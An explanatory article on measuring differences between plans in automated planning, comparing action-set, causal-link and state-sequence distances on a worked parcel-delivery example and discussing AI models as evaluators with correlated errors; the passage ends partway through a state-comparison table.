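# Measuring how different two plans are: action, causal-link and state-sequence distances, and their use in comparing AI planning traces

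## Planning problems, plans and what could make two plans different

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Most planning problems have many solutions, and researchers have proposed several formulas, called plan distances, for measuring how different two solutions to the same problem are. A plan distance is usually 0 for two plans that are alike in every feature it compares and 1 for two plans that share none of those features. The three best-known distances compare the actions in the plans, the causal links between those actions, and the states that the plans pass through. These distances can differ sharply for the same pair of plans, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether two planners, human or machine, had the same idea.

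### Facts, actions and goals

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. The example throughout is a small delivery job. A parcel at a depot, D, must reach a customer, C, and the firm must also send an invoice. Two vans, v1 and v2, start at the depot. Two roads lead from D to C, one through N and the other through S.

A fact is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "v1 is at D". A state is the set of all facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. The initial state here contains three facts: the parcel is at D, v1 is at D and v2 is at D. The roads never change, so they can be left out. The goal contains two facts, that the parcel is at C and that the invoice is sent. The goal includes no facts about the vans, so they may end up anywhere.

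Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The delivery job has four kinds of action. In these, v stands for either van, and x and y stand for two neighbouring places on a road.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load(v) | v at D, parcel at D | parcel in v | parcel at D |
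| drive(v, x, y) | v at x | v at y | v at x |
| unload(v) | parcel in v, v at C | parcel at C | parcel in v |
| invoice | none | invoice sent | none |

Anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) includes this rule in its definition of a planning problem. When states are sets of facts, the state after an action *a* is the old state, minus the facts that *a* makes false, plus the facts that *a* makes true.

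A plan is a sequence of actions that passes two tests, which Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, spell out. Call the initial state s₀ and the state after the i-th action sᵢ. The preconditions of the i-th action must all hold in sᵢ₋₁, and the goal must hold in the last state. The first plan for the delivery, P1, loads v1, drives it through N to C, unloads it and then sends the invoice. These are the facts that are true as it goes along:

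| Step of P1 | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (initial state) | v1 at D, v2 at D, parcel at D |
| 1. load v1 | v1 at D, v2 at D, parcel in v1 |
| 2. drive v1 D–N | v1 at N, v2 at D, parcel in v1 |
| 3. drive v1 N–C | v1 at C, v2 at D, parcel in v1 |
| 4. unload v1 | v1 at C, v2 at D, parcel at C |
| 5. invoice | v1 at C, v2 at D, parcel at C, invoice sent |

If the first two steps are swapped, the sequence is no longer a plan, because v1 has left D by the time it is due to be loaded. A plan only has to pass the two tests; it need not be short or sensible. The invoice can be sent any number of extra times, so this problem has infinitely many plans. Only twenty of them have five actions, the fewest possible, because there are two vans, two routes and five positions in the sequence where the invoice can go.

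### Causal links

The table of states shows what is true at each step of P1 but not why the step is there. A causal link gives a reason by recording that one action makes true a fact that a later action, or the goal, requires. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, write it as a triple of producer, fact and consumer. One such triple in P1 is (load v1, parcel in v1, unload v1), because loading puts the parcel in the van and unloading requires it to be there two drives later.

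No action between the producer and the consumer may undo the fact. *Partial-Order Planning*, a section of the online textbook at artint.info, illustrates this with a robot that has to bring someone coffee and collect the mail. The robot must be in the office when it hands over the coffee. Going to the mail room would take it out of the office, so it has to make that trip either before it arrives at the office or after it delivers the coffee.

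Planners commonly add two imaginary actions, a start whose effects are the initial state and a finish whose preconditions are the goal. With both, P1 has eight causal links. Three run from the start: v1 at D and the parcel at D, both for loading, and v1 at D again for the first drive. Three connect real actions: the parcel in v1 for unloading, v1 at N for the second drive, and v1 at C for unloading. The last two run to the finish, one for the delivered parcel and one for the sent invoice. Borrajo and Veloso leave out the start, which gives P1 five links. Any figure computed from causal links therefore depends on the convention used.

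Borrajo and Veloso use causal links to repair plans while a robot is carrying them out. In their example, a robot has to pick up two objects in different rooms, but it receives the second one from another robot on the way. The program deletes the links that existed only to obtain that object. It then deletes every action with no link left, because an action with no link leading onward does nothing for the goal. This reduces the five remaining actions to two.

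### Why anyone wants plans that differ

Diverse planning is the task of producing several plans for one problem that differ from each other by some distance. It grew out of cases where one valid plan is not enough.

One such case is a user whose preferences the planner has no record of. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, give the example of a business traveller who cares much more about the length of a flight than its price but would find it hard to quantify the trade-off. The remedy is to offer several plans in the hope that one suits, and a simple calculation in the paper shows why those plans should be varied. Suppose the user ranks two of five plans joint first, two joint second and one last, and the planner picks two at random. If both picks have the same rank, the chance that they include a favourite is 1/2. If their ranks differ, it is 3/4.

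A planner with no access to the ranking cannot spread its picks over the ranks directly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume that plans differing in their actions, states or causal links are less likely to please the user equally. This assumption is reasonable but can fail, since a firm with two identical vans would be equally happy with two plans that differ only in which van they use.

Another reason to want different plans is to have a backup. In *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues describe software that assembles a service from several smaller web services. If one assembly fails while running, the software should have another ready that is unlikely to fail at the same time. For the delivery firm, a second plan that uses the same road is a poor backup if the road floods, but it may be a good one if a tyre goes flat.

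Security analysts want varied plans for the opposite reason, because they want to stop the plans from working. In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) gave a planner the goals and abilities of a malicious employee and had it generate attacks on a document system. In one plan, the employee captures an administrator's password from network traffic, uses it to change the access rights on a secret file, and reads the file. Once the defenders block that attack, the planner can search for another. A list of near-copies of one attack would be of little use to the analysts.

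Newer applications extend the idea further. The planner in *Polyscene* has no goal. It starts from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and works out which wars could follow within five events, so that an organisation can prepare for several futures. Two scenarios count as different if they end differently. In *From Stories to Cities to Games*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026) generate alternative endings for a story and alternative ways through a Super Mario level. In all these applications, the user's purpose determines what counts as an alternative.

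Srivastava and colleagues wanted to compare plans in any subject area without needing an expert to decide which differences matter. They considered comparing plans by their actions, states or causal links. Katz and Sohrabi complain that planners have since implemented the same measure in different ways, and that many return a set of plans without identifying the measure used.

### When the planners are AI models

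The same question has come up recently among people who use AI models as evaluators, which solve or judge test items. They often use several models at once, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

Two studies count against that hope, because the models they tested often made the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% that independence would predict. Kohli estimates that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Stronger models also share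 errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from rival companies, each between 91% and 93% accurate at picking the better of two responses. The three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Agreement between models is still informative. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different families solve each problem separately and took the most common answer. In one test, Liu used that answer to choose among twelve solutions written by a single model. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the chosen solution was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the twelve. But counting votes cannot reveal when every model on the panel gives the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, but it happened on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice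 test.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote for the same question in different languages. In all 21 language pairs, the steps or their order sometimes differed even when the final answers agreed. Counting matching answers therefore doesn't measure whether the models reached them in the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a good sign when models take the same route to an answer. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Consensus* that independent solutions are stronger evidence when they agree on the steps than when they agree only on the answer. Their method weights each answer by how many models wrote down the steps behind it. It was right on 69.4% of questions, against 69.0% for a plain majority vote, but its advantage was 8.6 percentage points on tied votes. Kohli's results suggest instead that models take the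 same route because they share a blind spot. Both interpretations require a way to tell whether two routes are the same.

Planning problems make it easier to separate agreement from correctness than the items that Kohli and Liu used, which each have one correct answer. A planning problem has many correct answers, a simple program can check any of them, and each one lists its own steps. Several evaluators can therefore all succeed with quite different plans. In this setting, convergence means that evaluators produce plans more alike than expected under a stated baseline. The baseline matters because some similarity arises by chance. For example, two evaluators choosing at random among the twenty shortest delivery plans would pick the same van half the time.

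### Five plans for one delivery

Suppose that five evaluators receive the delivery problem and return these plans.

| Plan | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| P1 | load v1, drive v1 D–N, drive v1 N–C, unload v1, invoice |
| P2 | load v2, drive v2 D–N, drive v2 N–C, unload v2, invoice |
| P3 | load v1, drive v1 D–S, drive v1 S–C, unload v1, invoice |
| P4 | invoice, load v1, drive v1 D–N, drive v1 N–C, unload v1 |
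| P5 | drive v2 D–N, load v1, drive v1 D–N, drive v1 N–C, unload v1, invoice |

All five plans are valid, and each of the last four differs from P1 in one respect. P2 uses the other van, so four of its five actions are formally different, though a dispatcher with two identical vans might not notice. P3 goes through S, which could be unimportant, or essential if the road through N is flooded. P4 contains the same actions as P1, but the customer gets the bill before the goods. P5 unnecessarily sends the second van to N and leaves it there, which doesn't affect this parcel but might inconvenience whoever needs that van next.

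The definition of a plan does not mention strategy, so it cannot determine which of P2, P3, P4 and P5 are different strategies from P1. Readers may want to write down their own answer before looking at any formula.

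## Distance by the actions used

The simplest of the three distances requires only a list of the actions in each plan. Nguyen and colleagues treat two plans as sets of actions, A and B, and define the distance between them as

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The action-set distance between two plans is the share of their distinct actions that appear in only one of them. It is calculated by dividing the number of actions the plans have in common by the number of distinct actions that appear in at least one of them, then subtracting the result from 1. Two actions count as the same only if they match completely, so "load v1" is as different from "load v2" as it is from "invoice".

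P1 and P3 both load v1, unload it and send the invoice, and each has two drives that the other lacks. They share three actions out of seven, which gives a distance of 4/7, or 0.57. P2 shares only the invoice action with P1, which gives a distance of 8/9, or 0.89. P4 has the same actions as P1, so its distance is 0. P5 has all five of P1's actions and one more, so its distance is 1/6, or 0.17.

By this measure, using the other van is the largest of the four changes and billing the customer before delivery is no change, though a dispatcher might well think the early billing matters most and the choice of van not at all.

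### A measure from plan repair

Researchers first counted unshared actions to keep plans similar. A plan often has to change during execution because the world is not as expected or the goal is different. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared planning again from scratch with adapting the old plan. They argued that the new plan should stay close to the old one, and found that adapting the old plan achieved this better and could also be faster.

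*Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning* (Roberts, Howe and Ray, 2014) gives this distance as the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. The distance from P1 is 8 for P2, 4 for P3, 0 for P4 and 1 for P5. A small distance is preferable when a plan is already in progress, because a big change can cause surprise, irritation or wasted effort.

For plan repair, it makes sense to count a different van as a big change. If someone has already fuelled v1 and briefed its driver, switching to v2 wastes that work even when the vans are identical. The wasted work is irrelevant to whether two planners chose the same strategy, so a measure that suits plan repair may not suit that comparison.

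A raw count of unshared actions also grows with the length of the plans. Four unshared actions are most of a five-action plan but a small part of a hundred-action plan. Dividing the count by the number of actions that appear in at least one of the two plans corrects for this and keeps every distance between 0 and 1.

### Variants that give different answers

The divisor varies between papers. Srivastava and colleagues divide the number of unshared actions by the sum of the two plans' lengths. P1 and P3 have five actions each, so their distance becomes 4/10 instead of 4/7. Papers also use the same name for different measures. Katz and Sohrabi use "stability" for a ratio based on shared actions, whereas Fox and colleagues used it for a count.

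If no plan repeats an action, the two ratios rank pairs of plans in the same order. A distance of x under the first formula becomes x/(2 − x) under the second. The choice of formula matters when a planner has to reach a fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 that Roberts and colleagues set. At that threshold, P1 and P3 would be far enough apart under the first formula but too close under the second.

Counting repeated actions can change the distance much more. Katz and Sohrabi ignore repetitions in their definition, but note that the planner LPG-d counts them. Suppose a sixth evaluator returned P1 with the invoice sent 100 times. As sets of actions, this plan and P1 are identical, so the distance is 0. If every copy counts, they have five actions in common out of 104, and the distance is 0.95. IBM's *diversescore*, a program that scores sets of plans, offers both methods, so two people could run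 it on the same plans and report different results.

Some variants also consider the order of the actions. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, objected to plan stability because when an action happens can drastically change the outcome. They compare plans as the diff program compares two versions of a file. Their method finds the longest series of actions that occurs in both plans in the same order, with or without gaps, and counts the actions left over. For the plans "A, then B" and "B, then A", the longest such series is a single action. One action is left over in each plan, so the difference is 2, or 0.5 after dividing by the total of four actions. Plan stability gives 0 for the same pair.

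The leftover actions are also the edits that turn one plan into the other, so this measure is a form of edit distance. Turning P1 into P4 takes two edits, deleting the invoice at the end and inserting it at the start. Srivastava and colleagues also mention a cruder option, which is to compare the plans position by position. Every delivery action in P4 comes one step later than in P1, so the two plans differ at all five positions.

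| Difference from P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unshared actions | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Unshared actions ÷ actions in either plan | 8/9 | 4/7 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Unshared actions ÷ sum of lengths | 8/10 | 4/10 | 0 | 1/11 |
| Deletions and insertions | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Positions that differ | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Depending on the row of the table, P4 is identical to P1, slightly different from it or as different as possible. P5 also differs at every position, because one unnecessary drive at the start shifts every later action by one position. In *Measuring Plan Diversity*, Goldman and Kuter (2015) criticize earlier measures of this kind because they have no theoretical motivation and can give inconsistent results on the same plans. The table supports the second criticism.

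### Strengths and weaknesses

The main attraction of the action-set distance is that anyone can calculate it from two lists of actions, without knowing what the actions do. It even works on invalid plans, which AI models sometimes return. For example, a plan that drives v1 away before loading it fails, but comparing it with P1 still shows that it uses the same van and road. The drawback is that the distance between them is 0, even though the first plan doesn't work. Srivastava and colleagues list not using any information about the problem as both the advantage and the disadvantage of comparing actions.

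Every action has equal weight, so the distance depends on how finely the problem description divides the job into actions and on how much other work the plans share. The distance between P1 and P3 can therefore change while the choice between the two roads stays the same. If the description of the delivery problem left out N and S and made each road a single drive, the distance would fall from 4/7 to 2/5. With ten stops on each road instead of one, it would rise to 22/25. Adding the same ten office tasks to both original plans would reduce it from 4/7 to 4/17.

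Names distort the distance even more. P2 is at distance 8/9 from P1, and so is a plan in which v2 goes through S. Once the van is different, the choice of road doesn't affect the distance from P1, although the road may be all the firm cares about.

The same thing happens in standard test problems. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, compared two 15-action plans for a problem in which hoists and trucks move crates between depots. The plans were identical except that one used truck0 and the other truck1. They shared only the six actions that involve a hoist but no truck. The other nine actions in each plan differed, so the plans had 6 of 24 distinct actions in common and their distance was 0.75.

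Abdelwahed and colleagues then compared two plans that used the same truck and the same 15 actions in a different order. One plan put a particular crate in its final place at the tenth step, and the other did so at the end. They considered these plans different and the two plans with swapped trucks essentially the same. The action-set distance gave the reverse ranking, 0 for the reordered plans and 0.75 for the swapped trucks. Whether the reordered plans are different is open to dispute, since it may not matter when a crate arrives as long as it does, but it is harder to dispute that the plans with swapped trucks are essentially the same.

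Some planners, such as Katz and Sohrabi's, forbid every reordering of a plan they have already found. After finding P1, such a planner would never return P4. Katz and Sohrabi reason that reordered plans mostly pass through similar states, so the time is better spent looking for plans with different actions. This is sensible for many purposes, but a customer who objects to paying in advance would consider P4 meaningfully different from P1 and would not want it.

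Coman and Muñoz-Avila, in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, acknowledge that distances of this kind can miss differences that matter to users. They describe an alternative that bases the distance on features of the subject area. This is more useful in practice, but identifying those features first can take a lot of work.

### LPG-d, a planner that looks for distance

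Planners have also used the distance to guide their search. Srivastava and colleagues built it into LPG, a planner that starts with an incomplete plan and repairs one flaw at a time, for instance by adding an action to supply a missing fact. At each step, LPG lists the possible repairs and estimates the execution cost, time and further search each would require. The modified version, LPG-d, adds a fourth criterion, based on a reference plan it has already found. It roughly forecasts the actions each repair would lead to and penalizes the repair for every one that is in the reference plan but not yet in the new plan.

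Suppose that P1 is the reference and the new plan so far contains only the invoice. Finishing the job with v1 through N would add four more of P1's actions. Using v1 through S would add two, and using v2 would add none. If the other costs are equal, the penalty pushes the search towards v2, even if the vans are identical.

This reverses the method of Fox and colleagues, who had also modified LPG, but to penalise actions that took the new plan further from the old one.

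The user of LPG-d specifies how many plans to find and how far apart every pair must be. After each success, LPG-d chooses as its reference the plan that already has the most others at the required distance. It takes a plan from that group, removes some actions at random and restarts the search from what is left. If it keeps finding plans that are too similar, it increases the weight of the penalty for similarity.

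Unmodified LPG's search is partly random, so repeated runs may also find different plans. Srivastava and colleagues compared it with LPG-d on one logistics problem, using many settings that each specified a number of plans and a minimum distance between them. LPG-d solved 128 settings and unmodified LPG solved 78. LPG-d also took less time on average (16.7 seconds against 23.6), and its plans were farther apart, with a mean distance of 0.38 against 0.27.

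The gap in mean distance is hard to interpret because the two means cover different settings. If the additional settings that LPG-d solved required larger distances, they alone would have raised its mean. Nguyen and colleagues also report the same means, even though they divide by the number of actions in either plan instead of the sum of the plans' lengths. As written, the two formulas cannot both have produced these figures. Roberts and colleagues object more generally that many researchers judge a planner by the same distance that guided its search. A planner that gets credit for unshared actions will tend to find plans that contain them, whether or not those plans take a different approach.

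LPG-d is no longer the strongest planner for small sets of plans. Katz and Sohrabi tested it against their own planner on 1,276 problems, counting repeated actions as LPG-d does. Their planner found five plans at least 0.5 apart on 890 problems, and LPG-d did so on 652. LPG-d found 1,000 such plans on 234 problems, and their planner did so on only 3. Their planner stopped after finding 2,000 plans, so it had few to choose from.

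Srivastava and colleagues noticed that in some of LPG-d's results, almost all the unshared actions in a pair of plans could belong to one plan, which might simply be longer and worse than the other. P5 differs from P1 in this way. To prevent this, they split the distance into two parts, one for the actions found only in the first plan and one for those found only in the second. Each part must be at least d/γ, where d is the required distance and γ is a whole number. A larger γ allows a more uneven split. With the formula of Nguyen and colleagues, both parts are 2/7 for P1 and P3. For P1 and P5, they are 0 and 1/6, so that pair fails for any γ.

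This balancing constraint made some problems harder to solve. On a large problem about drivers and trucks, LPG-d solved 110 of 266 settings without the constraint, 109 with γ = 3 and 100 with γ = 2. On a storage problem, it solved 240 settings without the constraint, 206 with γ = 3 and 225 with γ = 2.

The constraint does not help when both plans contain useless actions. For example, a variant of P5 could have v2 drive to S instead of N. Each plan would then have one action that the other lacks, giving a perfectly balanced distance of 2/7, yet both would deliver the parcel in the same way. Roberts and colleagues later found that planners built to produce varied plans often returned plans with unnecessary actions.

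## Distance by causal links

The causal-link distance compares plans by what each action is for. It requires more information than the action-set distance, because finding the links in a plan means knowing the preconditions and effects of its actions.

### Extracting the links

Borrajo and Veloso extract links by going backwards through a plan with a list of needs. A need is a fact together with the later action that requires it. At first, the list contains the goal facts, which the imaginary finish action requires. At each action, the program checks whether the action makes any fact on the list true. If so, it records a link and deletes the need. It then adds the action's preconditions to the list.

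For P1, the list begins with the delivered parcel and the sent invoice. The last action sends the invoice and has no preconditions. Unloading v1 delivers the parcel and adds two preconditions to the list, that the parcel is in v1 and that v1 is at C. The drive from N brings v1 to C but requires v1 to be at N, and the drive from D brings v1 to N but requires it to be at D. Loading puts the parcel in v1 and requires both the van and the parcel to be at D. No actions are left, but three preconditions remain on the list, and the imaginary start action supplies all three from the initial state. This gives eight links, five of which also occur in P3.

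| Producer | Fact | Consumer | Also in P3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | v1 at D | load v1 | yes |
| start | parcel at D | load v1 | yes |
| start | v1 at D | drive v1 D–N | no |
| load v1 | parcel in v1 | unload v1 | yes |
| drive v1 D–N | v1 at N | drive v1 N–C | no |
| drive v1 N–C | v1 at C | unload v1 | no |
| unload v1 | parcel at C | finish | yes |
| invoice | invoice sent | finish | yes |

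Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula for links as for actions. If C(p) is the set of causal links in plan p, the distance between plans p and q is

1 − |C(p) ∩ C(q)| / |C(p) ∪ C(q)|

Two links match only if they have the same producer, fact and consumer. P1 and P3 have eight links each and share five. Six of their eleven distinct links therefore occur in only one plan, so the distance is 6/11, or 0.55. P2 shares only the invoice link with P1, which gives a distance of 14/15, or 0.93. P4 has the same eight links as P1, so its distance from P1 is 0.

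### Which links count

In P5, the unnecessary drive to N needs v2 to be at D, which the initial state supplies. If every satisfied precondition counts as a link, P5 has nine links and its distance from P1 is 1/9. But no later step needs v2 at N, so the extra link is not on any chain that ends at the goal. If only links on such a chain count, the distance is 0. To get this result, the backward procedure must add an action's preconditions to the list only when that action satisfies a need.

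The formula does not settle this choice. Nguyen and colleagues describe causal links as representing how actions contribute to the goals, which suggests a distance of 0. But they also define a link as any fact that one action produces and another consumes, which suggests 1/9. A distance of 0 seems better for deciding whether two evaluators had the same idea, because v2's trip plays no part in the delivery. A firm that needs v2 back at the depot would prefer a measure that counts the trip.

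Restricting the links in this way doesn't remove all padding (actions that contribute nothing to reaching the goal). Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, give the example of someone who fills a cup with water, empties it, refills it and puts it in a microwave. Every action is on a chain to the goal, because emptying the cup makes it possible to refill it and the microwave step needs a full cup. Yet the emptying and refilling could both be left out.

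The same thing can happen in the delivery problem. Suppose v1 picks up the parcel, drives to S and back to D, and then continues as in P1. The return trip puts v1 at D, where it must be to set off for N, so the detour is on a chain to the goal. This plan has ten links and shares seven with P1, so the distance between them is 4/11. A pointless trip by v1 therefore increases the restricted distance, although one by v2 does not.

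One could remove all redundant actions before comparing plans, but Fink and Yang report that finding a version of a plan from which no group of actions can be removed is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every plan. Redundant actions remain a practical problem, since *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025) notes that modern planners can produce plans that contain them.

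Other conventions change the distances too. Borrajo and Veloso omit the links from the initial state, which leaves P1 with one link for each action. The distances of P2, P3 and P4 then equal their action-set distances, so finding the links adds nothing for these plans.

*Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) compares a robot's plan with the plans a person expects from it. That paper and the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) use a stranger definition, in which a causal link runs from one action to the next action in the plan. This may only be loose notation. Taken literally, the definition removes the link between loading and unloading v1, because two drives come between them. P1 then has only two links, both of which depend on the road, and P3 is as far from P1 as possible.

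| Links counted | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every satisfied precondition and goal fact | 14/15 | 6/11 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Only links on a chain to the goal | 14/15 | 6/11 | 0 | 0 |
| No links from the initial state | 8/9 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Only links between consecutive actions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### The case for comparing purposes

According to *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023), causal links have become the main way to explain why a plan needs a particular action. The explanation is a chain of links from that action to the goal. For example, P1 loads v1 so that the parcel is in the van for unloading, and unloads v1 so that the parcel is at C. If two plans have the same links, their actions have the same explanations.

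For Srivastava and colleagues, the advantage of causal links is that they connect actions by cause instead of by position. Their example uses three independent actions, each achieving a different goal. One plan performs the actions all at once and another performs them in sequence, but both have the same causal links. A third plan replaces the second and third actions with versions that also require the goal achieved by the previous action. It goes through the same states as the sequential plan, but the two share only 2 of their 12 distinct links, so their causal-link distance is 5/6.

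This difference would matter to anyone who wanted a backup. If the first action fails in the sequential plan, the other two goals can still be achieved. In the third plan, the same failure prevents the second action and therefore the third.

The causal-link distance can also distinguish plans that contain the same actions. In the plan with the detour to S, v1 picks up the parcel first and takes it along. If v1 makes the detour before picking up the parcel, the actions are the same and the action-set distance is 0. But loading now depends on v1 having returned to D, not only on the initial state. One link in each plan is therefore different, which gives a causal-link distance of 2/11. The change could be important if the parcel is fragile.

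Moving the invoice to the start changes no links, because nothing in the problem description makes invoicing depend on delivery. The distance reflects only dependencies that the description includes. Adding the delivered parcel as a precondition of invoicing would make P4 invalid rather than more distant from P1.

### When two actions supply the same fact

So far, every need has had only one possible supplier. Suppose instead that the firm can send its invoice by email or by post. Neither action has preconditions, and either one makes "invoice sent" true. If an evaluator returns a plan with the delivery actions of P1, followed by the email and then the letter, it is unclear whether the email or the letter supplies the sent invoice that the goal requires.

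Linking either the email or the letter to the goal gives a valid set of links, because nothing undoes the fact in between. A program that always chooses the latest producer links the letter, while one that always chooses the earliest links the email. The two sets share the seven delivery links and differ in the eighth, which makes nine distinct links in total. Comparing the plan with itself therefore gives a distance of 2/9 when each copy's links are chosen by a different rule.

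The earliest and latest rules can put a plan at distance 1, the maximum, from itself. This happens, for example, when the plan consists of two actions without preconditions and each achieves the whole goal, because the two rules then produce sets with no links in common.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may have several valid sets of links, and say that they used the one their solver produced. Their planner, GP-CSP, turns a planning problem into a set of variables. Each variable stands for a fact needed at a certain step, and its value is an action that supplies the fact. The program then looks for a later action that requires the fact, which completes the link. If two actions can supply the same fact, the choice between them can depend on how the solver searches. A planner required to find plans a certain distance apart could therefore, in principle, return the same actions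 twice with different links.

A fixed rule for choosing the producer makes the results reproducible. Borrajo and Veloso's procedure in effect chooses the latest producer, since it works backwards and deletes each need as soon as it finds an action that supplies it. However, this choice can give a useless action the link that a useful one should have. Fink and Yang describe someone who pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and then puts the cup in a microwave. Microwaving gets the link because it is the last action to make the water hot, even though the water was already hot.

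The rule also makes the order of independent steps matter again. If a second evaluator posts the letter before sending the email, the email becomes the latest producer, and the distance between the two plans is 2/9. Always choosing the earliest producer has the same effect. With either rule, comparing links loses part of its main advantage, which was ignoring the order of independent steps.

Another option is to record every action that could have supplied the fact. *Multi-contributor causal structures for planning* criticises structures that allow only one supplier per need, partly because they cannot make use of redundancy in a plan. With every supplier recorded, the plan with both an email and a letter has the same nine links whichever comes first, so the two orderings are at distance 0. However, a superfluous supplier now counts as a difference, so this plan is at distance 1/9 from one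 that sends only the email.

Sreedharan and colleagues use a stricter rule for a different purpose, explaining why an action is required. They keep a link only if no other action before the consumer could have supplied the fact. In the invoice example, neither the email nor the letter has a link, since either would have been enough. The result no longer depends on the order of the actions, but the links also don't record how the firm sent the invoice, so a plan that used a fax and a courier instead would be at distance 0.

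Recording every supplier seems the safest of these options for comparing evaluators. The resulting links depend only on the plan and the problem description, and an extra link for an unnecessary letter is easier to notice than a link that has moved from one action to another.

### Links that name particular objects

P2, which uses a different van, is at distance 14/15 from P1 by causal links, compared with 8/9 by actions, because a link mentions two actions and a fact, and a different van in any of the three prevents a match. A plan that sends v2 through S is also at 14/15. As with the action-set distance, the choice of road has no effect once the van is different.

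Abdelwahed and colleagues found a similar effect with a related measure. They reduced each plan to groups of actions that depend on each other and compared the groups. For the two crate-moving plans that differed only in which truck they used, taking dependencies into account increased the distance from 0.75 for the actions alone to 0.86.

The obvious remedy for such a resource swap is to remove the van names from the links, so that "v1 at C" and "v2 at C" both become "a van at C". The distance from P1 to P2 is then 0, while the distance from P1 to P3 stays at 6/11. This requires first establishing that the vans are interchangeable, which a program can sometimes do from the problem description.

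Removing the names also hides how many vans a plan uses. In P5, the link for v2's unnecessary drive becomes identical to the link for v1's drive along the same road, so the distance falls from 1/9 to 0 even when every satisfied precondition counts. If there were two parcels, a plan that put both in one van would have the same set of links as a plan that sent two vans along the same road with one parcel each. Counting repeated links would restore the difference, but it would also make the distance sensitive to repetition elsewhere in the plan.

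Removing every object name discards too much information for this problem. The links through N and S both become "a drive brings something to a place from which another drive starts", so the distance no longer reflects the choice of road or van. P2, P3, P4 and P5 are then all at distance 0 from P1.

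## Distance by the sequence of states

The state-sequence distance compares the states that two plans produce, not the actions in them. It is the average difference between the states that the two plans reach at the same step.

### Two rules for plans of unequal length

The difference between two states, s and s′, is the share of their facts that are true in only one of them. Nguyen and colleagues write it as

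Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

Suppose the longer plan has k steps and the shorter one has k′. For the first k′ steps, each plan has a state to compare. The initial state is the same in both plans, so the sum leaves it out. The longer plan then has k − k′ surplus steps with no counterpart, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two ways of handling them. Under a full-difference rule, every surplus step counts as 1:

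(1/k) × [Δ(s₁, s′₁) + … + Δ(sₖ′, s′ₖ′) + (k − k′)]

Under a waiting rule, the shorter plan stays in its final state while the longer one finishes, so each surplus state has something to be compared with:

(1/k) × [Δ(s₁, s′₁) + … + Δ(sₖ′, s′ₖ′) + Δ(sₖ′₊₁, s′ₖ′) + … + Δ(sₖ, s′ₖ′)]

The full-difference rule is more common. Nguyen and colleagues used it in their experiments, and Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) adopted it in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*. Katz and Sohrabi measure similarity instead of distance, but their rule is equivalent because surplus states add nothing to the similarity.

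The rules agree for plans of equal length, but otherwise they can give very different distances. For example, the version of P1 that sends the invoice 100 times is at distance 0 from P1 under the waiting rule, because the extra invoices change no facts, but at distance 0.95 under the full-difference rule.

The gap is similar for Srivastava and colleagues' two plans, which perform the same three actions, one all at once and the other in sequence. The plans are 0.93 apart under the full-difference rule and 0.43 apart under the waiting rule, because the first has one step and the second has three.

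Srivastava and colleagues found experimentally that the state-sequence distance depended heavily on how much the plans differed in length. The full-difference rule guarantees some of this, since a plan twice as long as another is at least 1/2 away from it whatever states it passes through. Nguyen, Do and colleagues, in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, accept that long plans count as distant from short ones, noting that a user might prefer the longer plan, perhaps because its actions are cheaper. That is a fair reason to offer the user both plans, but a difference in length is weak evidence that two evaluators had different ideas, because the extra length may be padding.

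### The delivery plans, step by step

P1 and P3 have five steps each, so the two rules give the same result.

| After step | State in P1 | State in P3 | Shared facts ÷ all facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v1 at D, v2 at D, parcel in v1 | the same | 3/3 | 0 |
| 2 | v1 at N, v2 at D, parcel in v1 | v1 at S, v2 at D, parcel in v1 | 2/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | v1 at C, v2 at D, parcel in v1 | the same | 3/3 | 0 |
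| 4 | v1 at C, v2 at D, parcel at C | the same | 3/3 | 0 |
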